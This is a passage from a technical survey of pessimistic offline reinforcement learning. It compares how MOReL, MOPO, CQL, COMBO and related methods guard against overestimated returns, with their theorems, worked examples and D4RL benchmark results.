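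A penalty also reduces the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of a logged route worth 10 and nine untried routes worth 5, the optimizer wrongly chose an untried route over the logged one about 79 percent of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation (5 in that example) from each uncertain estimate lowers this to 19 percent, and subtracting two lowers it to 1.2 percent. But the penalty can also make the optimizer reject good routes. An untried route that is really worth 15 would beat the logged one 84 percent of the time without a penalty, but only 16 percent of the time with a penalty of two standard deviations.

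### From the theorems to the code

Both theorems require a bound on the distance between the learned and true dynamics, but an offline learner cannot compute that distance. The implementations therefore train an ensemble, a set of models fitted separately to the same data, and derive a measure of uncertainty from its predictions.

MOReL's ensemble consists of four networks that start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. For each pair (s, a), MOReL computes the largest distance between any two predictions of the next state. A pair counts as unknown if this disagreement exceeds a threshold, which Kidambi and colleagues set at the average disagreement on the logged pairs plus a multiple of its standard deviation. When an imagined trajectory reaches an unknown pair, it ends with a large negative reward. They tuned the multiple and the size of this reward. The procedure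 does not guarantee an error of at most α, because four networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

MOPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over next states, and u(s, a) is the largest standard deviation any of the five predicts. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to work well in practice. They also choose λ by hand instead of using its theoretical value, because a suitable λ is larger if u understates the true error and smaller if u overstates it. For most datasets, they tried λ values of 1 and 5 with imagined trajectories of one or five steps, and reported the best final performance.

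The predicted standard deviation is an odd choice of penalty, since it usually describes randomness in the environment. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the simulated robots in the standard benchmark are deterministic, so all prediction error there comes from the model. In those tests the predicted standard deviation can only stand in for model error. Where outcomes are random, it would also penalize chance events that the model predicts correctly.

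Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalty matters. On data from a partly trained half-cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, the average return was 6,406 with their penalty, 6,449 with a penalty based on disagreement and 6,409 with no penalty. Their penalty made the results more consistent, though, cutting the standard deviation across runs from 429 to 35. Penalizing the true model error, which only the experimenters could measure, raised the average return to 6,984. On similar data for a simulated walker, both practical penalties raised the return from about 1,420 to about 1,920. The penalty mattered far more on tasks that differed from the logged one.

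In practice, MOPO's penalty is usually too small to be admissible. In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) ran trained policies on twelve datasets and checked how often the penalty was at least as large as the error in the value target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Pessimistic value iteration, a framework that includes MOPO, requires this at every state and action. MOPO's penalty was large enough only 1 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, so its scores can't be credited to the framework's guarantee. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that such penalties mainly correct a different problem, untrained value estimates at the ends of short imagined trajectories.

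### Blocking or charging

Yu and colleagues defend the soft penalty by comparing it with MOReL's hard threshold. They argue that a policy should, in principle, be able to take a few risky actions and then return to the region where the model is reliable. Suppose a good route crosses three poorly logged states before returning to that region. If MOReL's detector flags the first of them, the route ends there and the policy gets none of the reward beyond it. MOPO instead subtracts λ times the discounted uncertainty of the three steps, and a high enough return later in the route can make up for this penalty.

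A falsely predicted return can offset a soft penalty just as a real one can. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 100 in a region where the penalty λu is 5, the penalty won't keep the policy out. MOReL blocks the region whatever the predicted reward, provided that its detector flags it. Its threshold only has to put each state-action pair on the correct side, while a soft penalty has to be roughly the right size at every uncertain pair.

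Choosing the threshold is still difficult. Kidambi and colleagues varied it on the simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, setting it as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log. In this experiment, crossing the threshold ended the episode with no further penalty.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log | Return in the pessimistic process | Real return |
|---|---|---|
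| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No blocking | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With thresholds up to a multiple of 1, the real return was higher than the return in the pessimistic process, as expected of a cautious estimate. With looser thresholds the real return was lower, and without blocking the model overstated it by about 850. The strictest threshold gave the worst policy of all, even though it didn't lead to an overstated return. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to frequent sudden endings, which make the pessimistic process hard to optimize.

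A soft penalty involves a similar choice. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports training a simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D, with a version of MOPO. A larger penalty weight λ kept the policy in less uncertain states and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward, but also lowered the imagined reward for the task.

Blocking and penalizing can also be combined. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a soft penalty inside a trusted region and ends imagined trajectories when they leave it. The bound on the resulting loss combines twice the penalty that the optimal policy would accumulate, as in MOPO, with a term that depends on the chance of leaving the trusted region, as in MOReL.

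### The 2020 results

Kidambi and colleagues saw a late drop in performance in policies trained without a safeguard, but not in those trained with the pessimistic process. On the same data, the pessimistic policies' performance in the real environment rose almost steadily and remained stable. Their return in the pessimistic process followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much. In this respect, the practical version behaved as Theorem 1 predicts, although its detector had no guarantee.

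MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of four simulated robots and five ways of collecting data. On the hopper, it used data from a policy that scored about 1,200 to learn one that scored 3,642, while the best earlier method reached 2,774. When an untrained random policy collected the same amount of data, MOReL's score fell to 2,354 on the hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the four-legged ant. This fits the theory, since a good policy soon leaves the region that random behavior covers.

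The usual basis for comparison is D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Its locomotion part covers the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, each with four kinds of data, from random behavior to a mixture that includes expert behavior. Kidambi and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Method | Average D4RL score, 2020 |
|---|---|
| MOReL | 64.4 |
| CQL | 54.9 |
| MOPO | 36.6 |

The figures for MOPO and CQL come from the papers that introduced those methods. MOReL outscored MOPO on all eight hopper and walker datasets but scored lower on all four half-cheetah datasets. These results don't isolate the effect of blocking uncertain parts of the model rather than penalizing them, because the two methods also used different policy optimizers and different measures of uncertainty. MOReL's imagined trajectories could also run for hundreds of steps, compared with at most five for MOPO on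 these datasets.

A comparison between MOPO and MBPO is more informative, because MOPO is essentially MBPO with a penalty. The penalty raised the average score from 23.5 to about 37 and improved results on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the hopper dataset with expert behavior, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. On the same data, imitating the logged actions scored 111.9 and MOReL scored 108.7. By MOPO's theorem, the learned policy should perform nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, as a policy that copies the log would most likely do. With the practical penalty, however, the learned policy performed far worse than imitation.

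### Penalties after 2020

Much of MOPO's weak performance in 2020 seems to be due to its settings and code rather than to soft penalties themselves. MOPO averaged 67.6 in the comparison by Akgül and colleagues, which used newer versions of the same twelve datasets and took most of MOPO's results from a public software library. It scored 74.9 on the troublesome hopper dataset, but with a standard deviation of 44.2 across runs.

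*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty with the true prediction error along imagined trajectories and found that some tracked the error surprisingly well. It also found that much longer imagined trajectories, combined with larger penalties, typically improved the results, although the common practice is to take only a few steps. Benechehab and colleagues question the need for an ensemble. They use a single model that predicts the components of the next state one after another, basing each prediction partly on the components already predicted. This lets the model learn how the components depend on each other, for instance when two are the sine and cosine of the same angle. With MOPO's algorithm, their model outperformed ensembles on D4RL.

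Another line of work changes what the penalty measures. MOPO penalizes a wrong prediction of the next state even when the predicted and true states are equally valuable, in which case the error does no harm. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) addresses this with a method called MOBILE, which draws several next states from the learned models, computes the value target for each, and penalizes the spread of these targets. A large disagreement about the next state therefore adds little penalty if it barely affects the value, but a small one can add a lot when, for example, a robot is about to fall. Sun et al. report that this penalty is much closer to the true error in the value target than the alternatives they tested.

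The supporting theory resembles MOPO's. If the penalty is at least as large as the error in the value target everywhere, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the penalty that the optimal policy accumulates. This condition is again hard to meet. Akgül and colleagues found that MOBILE's penalty was large enough between 3 and 85 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Instead of sampling next states, their own method, MOMBO, approximates how uncertainty about the next state passes through each layer of the Q-function's network, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting standard deviation from the value target. Its penalty was large enough between 16 and 74 percent of the time, and more than half the time on four of the twelve datasets.

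Better coverage of the error didn't raise the final scores. MOMBO averaged 79.5 and MOBILE 79.8, although MOMBO learned faster. Both scored well above MOPO, so measuring uncertainty in the value target seems to help even when the penalty is often too small to satisfy the theorem.

Research in 2026 has moved further from fixed penalties on single steps. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) calls such penalties the typical approach and warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often reduce performance. It instead includes uncertainty about the dynamics in the objective, so that the learned values account for how that uncertainty affects long-term reward. *VIPO* also warns that heuristic uncertainty estimates may be unreliable, and uses feedback from value estimates to train a better dynamics model.

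Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty but keep the threshold. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and ends an imagined trajectory when the models disagree too much. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalize the ending, and it uses the estimated value of the last state in place of the missing steps. The policy learns to do well on average across the models and can use its memory of earlier steps to adapt to the environment it meets. The best threshold on almost all datasets was the highest uncertainty in the log, which corresponds to the best setting in MOReL's hopper experiment. This threshold allowed imagined trajectories of several hundred steps. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because short trajectories rely heavily on value estimates,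 which were far too high.

In Ni and colleagues' comparison of published scores, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, above MOPO's 70.3 and close to MOBILE's 80.0, but below VIPO's 83.6. They also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY. A small penalty left the average almost unchanged, at 80.4, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely by dataset. On the hopper data from a partly trained policy, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

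The right degree of caution varies between datasets, and it can't be determined from the logged data alone. Ni and colleagues choose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Kidambi and colleagues also used trial runs in the real environment to choose MOReL's settings. Akgül and colleagues object that such tuning contradicts the central assumption of offline learning, which rules out trial runs. They therefore also compared MOPO, MOBILE and MOMBO using one fixed penalty coefficient, on datasets that mixed behavior of different quality. When 1 percent of the data came from the better policy, the average scores were 27.9 for MOPO, 32.4 for MOBILE and 37.0 for MOMBO.

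## Lowering value estimates instead of correcting a model

MOPO and MOReL need a measure of how uncertain the dynamics model is, and the measures used in practice often miss large errors. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) needs neither a dynamics model nor an uncertainty measure. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note that earlier methods that tried to estimate how far each Q-value could be trusted generally performed poorly, because offline learning demands very accurate uncertainty estimates. CQL instead fits a Q-function directly to the log and lowers the values of actions that the log supports poorly, even when those values are correct.

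### How untried actions inflate the values

For each logged step (s, a, r, s′), Q-learning algorithms move Q(s, a) toward the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

This update is called a Bellman backup. The log contains s, a, r and s′, but the current policy chooses a′, and the behavior policy may never have tried that action in s′. If it never did, the value of a′ is a guess based on similar cases. Since s′ is always logged, only the actions can be unfamiliar during training. The finished policy may also reach unfamiliar states.

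The policy chooses a′ because its estimated value is high, so the optimizer's curse applies to these guesses. The inflated value becomes part of Q(s, a), and backups then carry it to earlier steps. If choosing the best-looking action adds an error of 1 at every next state, the Q-values end up too high by γ/(1−γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. A neural network can make this worse because raising the value of a logged action may also raise the values of similar untried actions, and the estimates may then never converge.

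*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the error in these guesses extrapolation error. In one of its experiments, two copies of the same algorithm learned to control the simulated hopper from identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the learner soon switched to non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated, and its value estimates diverged.

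Their remedy, BCQ, only chooses among actions that resemble the logged ones. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a strict version of this rule eliminates extrapolation error, and the learned policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from every logged state. Among value-based methods, this comes closest to SAM. But with continuous actions, BCQ has to learn which actions are plausible in each state. Kumar and colleagues object that most methods of this kind are only as good as their estimate of the behavior policy, which is hard to obtain when the data come from several sources.

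### The CQL objective

CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared error and chooses the Q-function that minimizes

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

E_D is an average over the logged data. E_μ averages over the logged states but draws the actions from a distribution μ(a | s) that favors actions with high current values. The penalty therefore lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of logged actions, while the squared error keeps the values of logged actions near their targets. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

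With a single state and a separate value for each action, the solution takes two lines. The behavior policy takes action a with probability π_β(a), so the terms that involve Q(a) are

α · (μ(a) − π_β(a)) · Q(a) + ½ · π_β(a) · (Q(a) − y(a))²

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(μ(a) − π_β(a)) + π_β(a)(Q(a) − y(a)) = 0, and therefore

Q(a) = y(a) − α · (μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1)

An action loses value if μ chooses it more often than the behavior policy did, and gains value if μ chooses it less often.

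Suppose the behavior policy π_β takes a common action 80 percent of the time and a rare one 20 percent of the time, while the learned policy μ reverses these shares. With α = 0.5, the value estimate for the common action rises by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the estimate for the rare one falls by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The learned policy's estimated value changes by 0.2 × 0.375 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.125. The behavior policy's estimated value does not change, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.2 × 1.5.

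So even if both targets are exactly right, CQL overrates the common action, and its values are not a lower bound for every action. They are a lower bound for the policy's expected value, because when the policy π equals μ, the fall is always α times

χ² = Σ (π(a) − π_β(a))² / π_β(a)

summed over all actions. This quantity is 2.25 in the example. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree.

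Without the upward push on logged actions, every value would be lowered. In the example, the common action would lose 0.125 and the rare one 2, so the policy's value would fall by 1.625. Kumar and colleagues added the push because choosing a policy requires only its expected value, and bounding the value of every action makes the estimates needlessly low. Levine and colleagues also describe the version without the push as too conservative.

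μ is usually proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The term that lowers value estimates then becomes the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, which is a smooth version of the maximum. Adding this to a standard algorithm takes about 20 lines of code.

### What the theorems promise

Kumar and colleagues extend the one-state result to whole decision processes. With high probability, the learned value V̂(s) and the true value V(s) of a policy π satisfy, at every logged state,

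V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · Σ[χ²] + Σ[c/√n]

Here Σ[…] is the expected discounted sum over the states that π visits from s onward, n is the number of times a state appears in the log, and c depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the required confidence. The last term allows for the chance that the logged outcomes were luckier than average.

The theorem guarantees a lower bound only if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh this sampling error. Suppose the rare action's target in the example is 2 too high. The policy takes this action 80 percent of the time, so its value is 1.6 too high. The penalty lowers the value by only 1.125, but an α of about 0.72 would offset the error. Four times as much data halves the α that the theorem requires. If π copies the behavior policy exactly, however, χ² is zero, so no α can offset sampling error.

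The actions must also be in the data's support, meaning that the behavior policy takes them with positive probability. Otherwise μ(a)/π_β(a) divides by zero, and the penalty lowers the action's value without limit because no logged outcome counteracts the penalty. For states missing from the log, the theorem replaces c/√n with a very large number, so its guarantee is weak for a policy that soon reaches such states.

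The lower bound holds for the policy that μ represents, but the policy keeps changing during training, and the next one may give more probability to exactly the actions whose values CQL has just raised. If the policy in the example switched entirely to the common action before μ was updated, CQL would overestimate its value by 0.375. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the total variation distance between the two policies is at most χ² divided by the largest ratio μ(a)/π_β(a). In the example, this limit is 2.25/4, or about 0.56. The exact limit there is 0.6, where the new policy equals the behavior policy. To keep policy changes small, they train the policy with a learning rate three to ten times lower than that of the Q-function.

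Their safe-improvement theorem compares the learned policy with the behavior policy. It starts from an empirical decision process, in which every transition is as likely as it was in the log. If CQL finds its best policy exactly, this policy maximizes the empirical return minus α/(1−γ) times the average χ² over the states it visits. The behavior policy pays no penalty, so the learned policy must beat it in the empirical process by at least its own penalty. With high probability, the real return then satisfies

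J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ

where ζ is a bound on the sampling error minus the improvement in the empirical process. When the improvement is larger, ζ is negative and the learned policy is really better. The sampling error shrinks with more data, but it contains the same large factor γ/(1−γ)² as Ross and Bagnell's bound, so a small log can make the guarantee very weak.

The proofs assume a separate value for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear Q-functions and, under a simplified theory, to neural networks, but they leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

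### Predicted and actual returns in 2020

They also checked the lower bound with ordinary deep networks. For three hopper datasets, they subtracted each policy's actual discounted return from the average value its Q-function predicted, so a positive difference means overestimation. The medium data come from a partly trained policy, the medium-expert data add expert behavior, and the mixed data combine several policies.

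| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the push on logged actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 20 Q-functions | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| Lowest of 2 Q-functions | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the return on all three datasets, and the full version's estimates were much closer. This is good evidence that the penalty stops the runaway growth in value estimates, though the results come from one simulated robot and compare only averages. They don't directly count against MOPO and MOReL, because the ensembles in the table are Q-functions trained by ordinary backups, not dynamics models.

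A separate test on expert hopper data compared the values of logged actions with the highest value among randomly drawn actions. With BEAR, the best random action had the higher value, the gap grew during training, and performance eventually collapsed. With CQL, the logged actions generally had higher values. Keeping the policy near the data, as BEAR does, therefore doesn't guarantee that the Q-function ranks actions correctly.

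CQL's scores were strongest on data of mixed quality. On walker data that combined random and expert behavior, it scored 91.1, while no other method exceeded 2.7. In two medium-sized mazes, where a simulated ant had to combine parts of different logged routes, CQL reached the goal 61 and 54 percent of the time, while the best result of any other method was 8 percent. Imitating the logged actions still worked better on some tasks, such as turning a pen with a robotic hand, where imitation scored 56.9 and CQL about 40.

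### COMBO: the same penalty on imagined data

CQL learns only from logged states, so it gives up the main advantage of a dynamics model, which can show a policy what lies beyond them. *COMBO* (2021), by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, restores the model but not the uncertainty estimate. It trains the Q-function on a mixture of logged and imagined transitions, pushing values down on the state-action pairs that the policy reaches in the model and up on the logged pairs. With a separate value for each pair, every update gives

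Q(s, a) = y − β · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / d_f(s, a)

where β plays the role of α, ρ is the pair's share of the imagined data, d its share of the log, and d_f its share of the training mixture. A pair that is equally common in the log and in imagination pays nothing. If half of the mixture is real and the current policy generates the rest, a pair that never occurs in the log pays 2β. In CQL the corresponding penalty has no limit. COMBO can keep it finite because the model supplies a predicted outcome for the pair.

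*COMBO* proves that, for a large enough β, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value on average over the starting states. Unlike CQL, it may overestimate the value of individual logged states. In its safe-improvement theorem, the error from limited data is proportional to the share of real transitions in the mixture, while the error from the model's inaccuracy grows with the share of imagined ones. The guarantee therefore still depends on model error, and β must be large enough to outweigh it, although the learner never estimates that error for individual state-action pairs.

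To support the case against uncertainty estimates, the paper tested MOPO's penalty on two tasks that differed from the logged ones. It failed to predict the model's true error accurately on either. This shows a weakness in one measure, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* later found others that tracked the error well. COMBO did perform better on such tasks, though. In one, the data showed a half-cheetah learning to run, and the new goal was to jump as high as possible:

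| Method | Average return on the jumping task |
|---|---|
| COMBO | 5,309 |
| MOPO | 4,017 |
| MOReL | 3,229 |
| Best logged episode | 1,809 |
| CQL | 741 |

CQL did worse than the best episode in its training data. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, COMBO averaged 66.8, slightly above MOReL and well above CQL. Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose COMBO's settings without trial runs in the real environment. For each task, they picked the settings that gave imagined state-action pairs the lowest values relative to logged ones.

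### Too much caution on mixed data

CQL's penalty depends on how often the behavior policy took an action relative to the alternatives. Suppose a log contains actions by an expert and a novice, who choose different actions in some state. If half of the logged actions there are the expert's, a policy that always copies the expert has a χ² of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If only a tenth are the expert's, χ² is 9. These values are the same whether the expert's action appears ten times or ten thousand times, so for a given α the penalty can stay high even when the data strongly indicate that the action is good.

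Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on such mixtures, combining random and expert data for the walker and the half-cheetah. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 percent, even though each dataset contained a million steps and therefore at least 100,000 expert steps. Their own method samples rare kinds of transitions more often and lets the policy move some distance from the behavior policy before the full penalty applies.

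A single α also has to suit every state. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, nearly all logged actions lead toward the goal, and the policy should copy them to avoid hitting the walls. In the rooms, the logged actions go in many directions and most don't help, so the policy should pick the few good ones. Even with the α that worked best in trial runs, CQL failed because it copied the aimless behavior in the rooms. With a smaller α, it hit the walls in the hallways.

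They prove that this is a general limit on methods that penalize distance from the behavior policy equally everywhere. If a good policy must depart much further from the behavior policy in some states than in others, even the best α may allow little safe improvement. Their modification, ReDS, also lowers the values of logged actions that look poor, which leaves the policy freer to choose among logged actions without encouraging it to try new ones. ReDS solved the maze 80 percent of the time. In two larger ant mazes with unevenly noisy data, it raised the scores from 55 to 73 and from 42 to 53. With data biased toward certain routes, it made little difference in one maze and lowered the score from 50 to 45 in the other.

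### CQL in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to make CQL less pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026) list six earlier methods with this aim in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and note that CQL's performance is highly sensitive to α. Their version calculates targets from many consecutive logged steps instead of one. This draws the values toward those of the behavior policy, so a mild penalty is enough. They prove that, ignoring sampling error, a mixture of the learned policy and the behavior policy performs at least as well as the behavior policy alone.

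The best recent scores come from methods that restrain the policy instead of lowering its values. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) trains a policy to choose high-value actions while staying close to the logged ones. The method averaged 74.8 on ten groups of tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. On D4RL's six ant mazes it averaged 90.2, whereas CQL's scores from 2020 average 50.6. It drops the earlier ReBRAC's penalty on value targets because that penalty had made little difference. It is still somewhat pessimistic about values, since the policy is trained using the lowest of four Q-functions' estimates for each action.

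CQL no longer appears in every comparison. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026), for example, compares its method with nine others on OGBench, but not with CQL. CQL still performs respectably on the older locomotion tasks. Across eight datasets in *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it averages 77.5, slightly more than the original ReBRAC's 75.9, though the best method there, DMG, averages 90.0.

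CQL is also a component of other methods. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies offline with CalQL, a descendant of CQL, before they continue learning in the real environment. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) uses CQL's values to steer a finished policy, which improved the result in 4 of 12 cases. The theory in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) assumes a pessimistic learner, and the paper uses CQL because it fits this assumption more closely than the paper's usual learner.

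## Do these methods guard against the same failure?

SAM, MOReL, MOPO and CQL all keep an optimizer away from behavior that the log does not support, but the papers describe the danger differently. Stern and Juba describe it as an action that turns out to be inapplicable, the MOReL and MOPO papers as a wrong dynamics model, and the CQL paper as an inflated value. These may all be descriptions of the same failure, and the best argument for that is the close correspondence between SAM and MOReL.

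### SAM as MOReL with exact knowledge

MOReL calls a state-action pair known if the learner can guarantee that its model is within α of the true dynamics there. In a STRIPS domain, the learner can check this against the log, because the real action model is one of the models consistent with it. If every consistent model gives the same result for action a in state s, that is also the real result, and the pair is known with α equal to 0. If two consistent models disagree, either could be right, so the pair is unknown.

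SAM allows an action exactly where all the consistent models agree. This follows from Stern and Juba's bounds on preconditions and effects. Let C be the set of facts that hold before every logged use of a. A consistent model can take any subset of C as the preconditions of a.

If state s contains all of C, every consistent model allows action a in s. The models may list different effects, but any effect on which they differ is already true in s, as in SAM's safety proof, so they all predict the same next state.

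If s lacks some fact in C, the model that requires all of C forbids a in s, while the model without preconditions allows it. Both models fit the log, so the pair (s, a) is unknown. SAM requires all of C, so it allows the known pairs and forbids the unknown ones. The log contains only successful actions, so a model without preconditions always fits it, and no pair is ever known to fail.

MOReL sends unknown state-action pairs to HALT, from which no goal is reachable. SAM rules out the same plans by declaring the action "not applicable". SAM's soundness is therefore a special case of MOReL's Theorem 1. The theorem's term S is 0 because the initial state is known, and its term A is 0 because α is 0, so a plan's return in the pessimistic process cannot exceed its real return. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a plan that succeeds in the pessimistic process has a positive return there.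 Its real return must then also be positive, so the plan reaches the goal.

Neither method is limited to state-action pairs that appear in the log. Kidambi and colleagues note that how far a learner can generalize depends on how much nearby data it has and how it represents states. The STRIPS representation helps greatly with this. Once the log includes the drive from B to C with the package in two different places, SAM allows that drive wherever the package is.

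Ni and colleagues describe conservative reinforcement learning in general as a worst-case problem,

max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

where m ranges over the uncertainty set, the set of all models that remain plausible given the data. They count both MOPO and BCQ as versions of this problem that differ in their uncertainty sets and in how strictly they insist on the worst case. SAM fits the same description. Its uncertainty set contains all the consistent action models, and SAM's own model is the worst of them for every plan at once, because a plan that works in that model works in all the others. An ordinary planner can therefore solve the worst-case problem by searching with a single model.

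This case is unusually easy. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attributes overestimated rewards to the optimizer's curse, also arrives at a worst-case problem. Finding the worst case in that problem is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

Neural networks have no simple bounds describing the whole uncertainty set, so MOReL trains four plausible models and checks whether they agree. Such a sample can miss a disagreement. Suppose a state lacks one fact in C, and a randomly drawn consistent model lists that fact as a precondition half the time. Four independent draws would all allow the action one time in 16, and if they also predicted the same effects, the detector would count the state-action pair as known. Twenty draws would all allow it only about one time in a million. But networks trained on the same data are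 not independent draws, so even a large number of them can share a mistake.

SAM checks every model in its class, but this helps only if the class contains the real one. In the flu medicine example, where the allergic reaction depends on two conditions, every consistent STRIPS model wrongly predicts that the medicine is harmless for a patient with both. An ensemble fails in the same way when all its members make the same false prediction.

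### The known-unknown split before MOReL

The division into known and unknown is older than both methods. Kidambi and colleagues trace it to E³ and R-MAX, the first algorithms known to solve finite Markov decision processes by trial and error in polynomial time. These algorithms treat part of the environment as known once the agent has enough experience of it to estimate its transitions accurately. R-MAX then assigns the highest possible reward to everything unknown, so the agent explores the unknown parts and either collects high rewards or learns that there are none.

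MOReL keeps the division between known and unknown, but gives the unknown part the lowest reward instead of the highest because it cannot learn from a failed attempt. Its proof also draws on the analysis of E³, which showed that any policy earns similar returns in two decision processes with similar transitions. SAM also reversed an optimistic method, since Stern and Juba took their bounds on preconditions and effects from earlier work, including Walsh and Littman's.

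### One shortcut under every method

Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to load the package. Loading earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The best plan is to drive to B and then load, which earns the reward on the second step, for a return of 0.9. A permissive learner's model doesn't require the truck to be at B, so it predicts that the truck can load the package immediately from A. The planner chooses this shortcut because its predicted return is 1, but the loading fails and the actual return is 0.

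Assume that every method predicts the two-step plan correctly and scores it at 0.9. The model-based methods then treat the shortcut as follows:

| Method | Score of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive learner | 1 | Shortcut |
| SAM | Not applicable | Two-step plan |
| MOReL, if its detector flags the shortcut | −8 | Two-step plan |
| MOReL, if its networks agree on the mistake | 1 | Shortcut |
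| MOPO with the true error, λ = 9 | −8 | Two-step plan |
| MOPO, if its networks agree on the mistake, λ = 1 | 0.95 | Shortcut |

SAM excludes the shortcut because the truck was at B in every logged case of loading a package there. MOReL, with κ = 1, keeps the predicted reward of 1 but adds a penalty of −1 for every later step, and these penalties are worth −9 in total.

MOPO's theory gives λ = γ · r_max/(1−γ) = 0.9 · 1/0.1 = 9. The model predicts that the package will be on the truck, but in reality nothing changes, so the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1 and the score is 1 − 9 = −8. The penalty of 9 is much larger than the example needs, since the model overstates the shortcut's return by only 1.

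The networks could easily all make this mistake. In the log, the truck and the package are both at B before every loading there, so a network can learn to predict loading from the package's location alone. If all the networks do this, MOPO may assign an uncertainty of only 0.05. With λ = 1, one of the values Yu and colleagues tried, the shortcut scores 0.95 and beats the two-step plan. With λ = 9, it would score 0.55 and lose. SAM avoids the mistake by requiring both the truck and the package to be at B, because the log cannot show which location matters.

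CQL has no model that could predict a successful loading from A. It learns from the log that loading at B is worth 1 and driving there is worth 0.9. But a Q-function may also assign a value of about 1 to loading from A, because the action looks similar to loading at B. CQL lowers this value, and no logged outcome raises it again because nobody tried loading from A, so the policy drives to B. It would do the same even if loading from A worked, and so would SAM's planner.

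In this example, every method is meant to stop an optimizer from choosing an untried option that looks good only because of an error. But the error CQL guards against doesn't require a false prediction about the next state. If such errors can also occur in methods with a dynamics model, a penalty on model uncertainty may be correcting errors that don't come from the model.

### Failure with a perfect model

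Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. If wrong predictions were the only problem, the results should have improved. With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero, and the methods reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning on short imagined trajectories.

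They used nine D4RL datasets, with three kinds of data for each of three simulated robots. The averages for each robot are below, along with those for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
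| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

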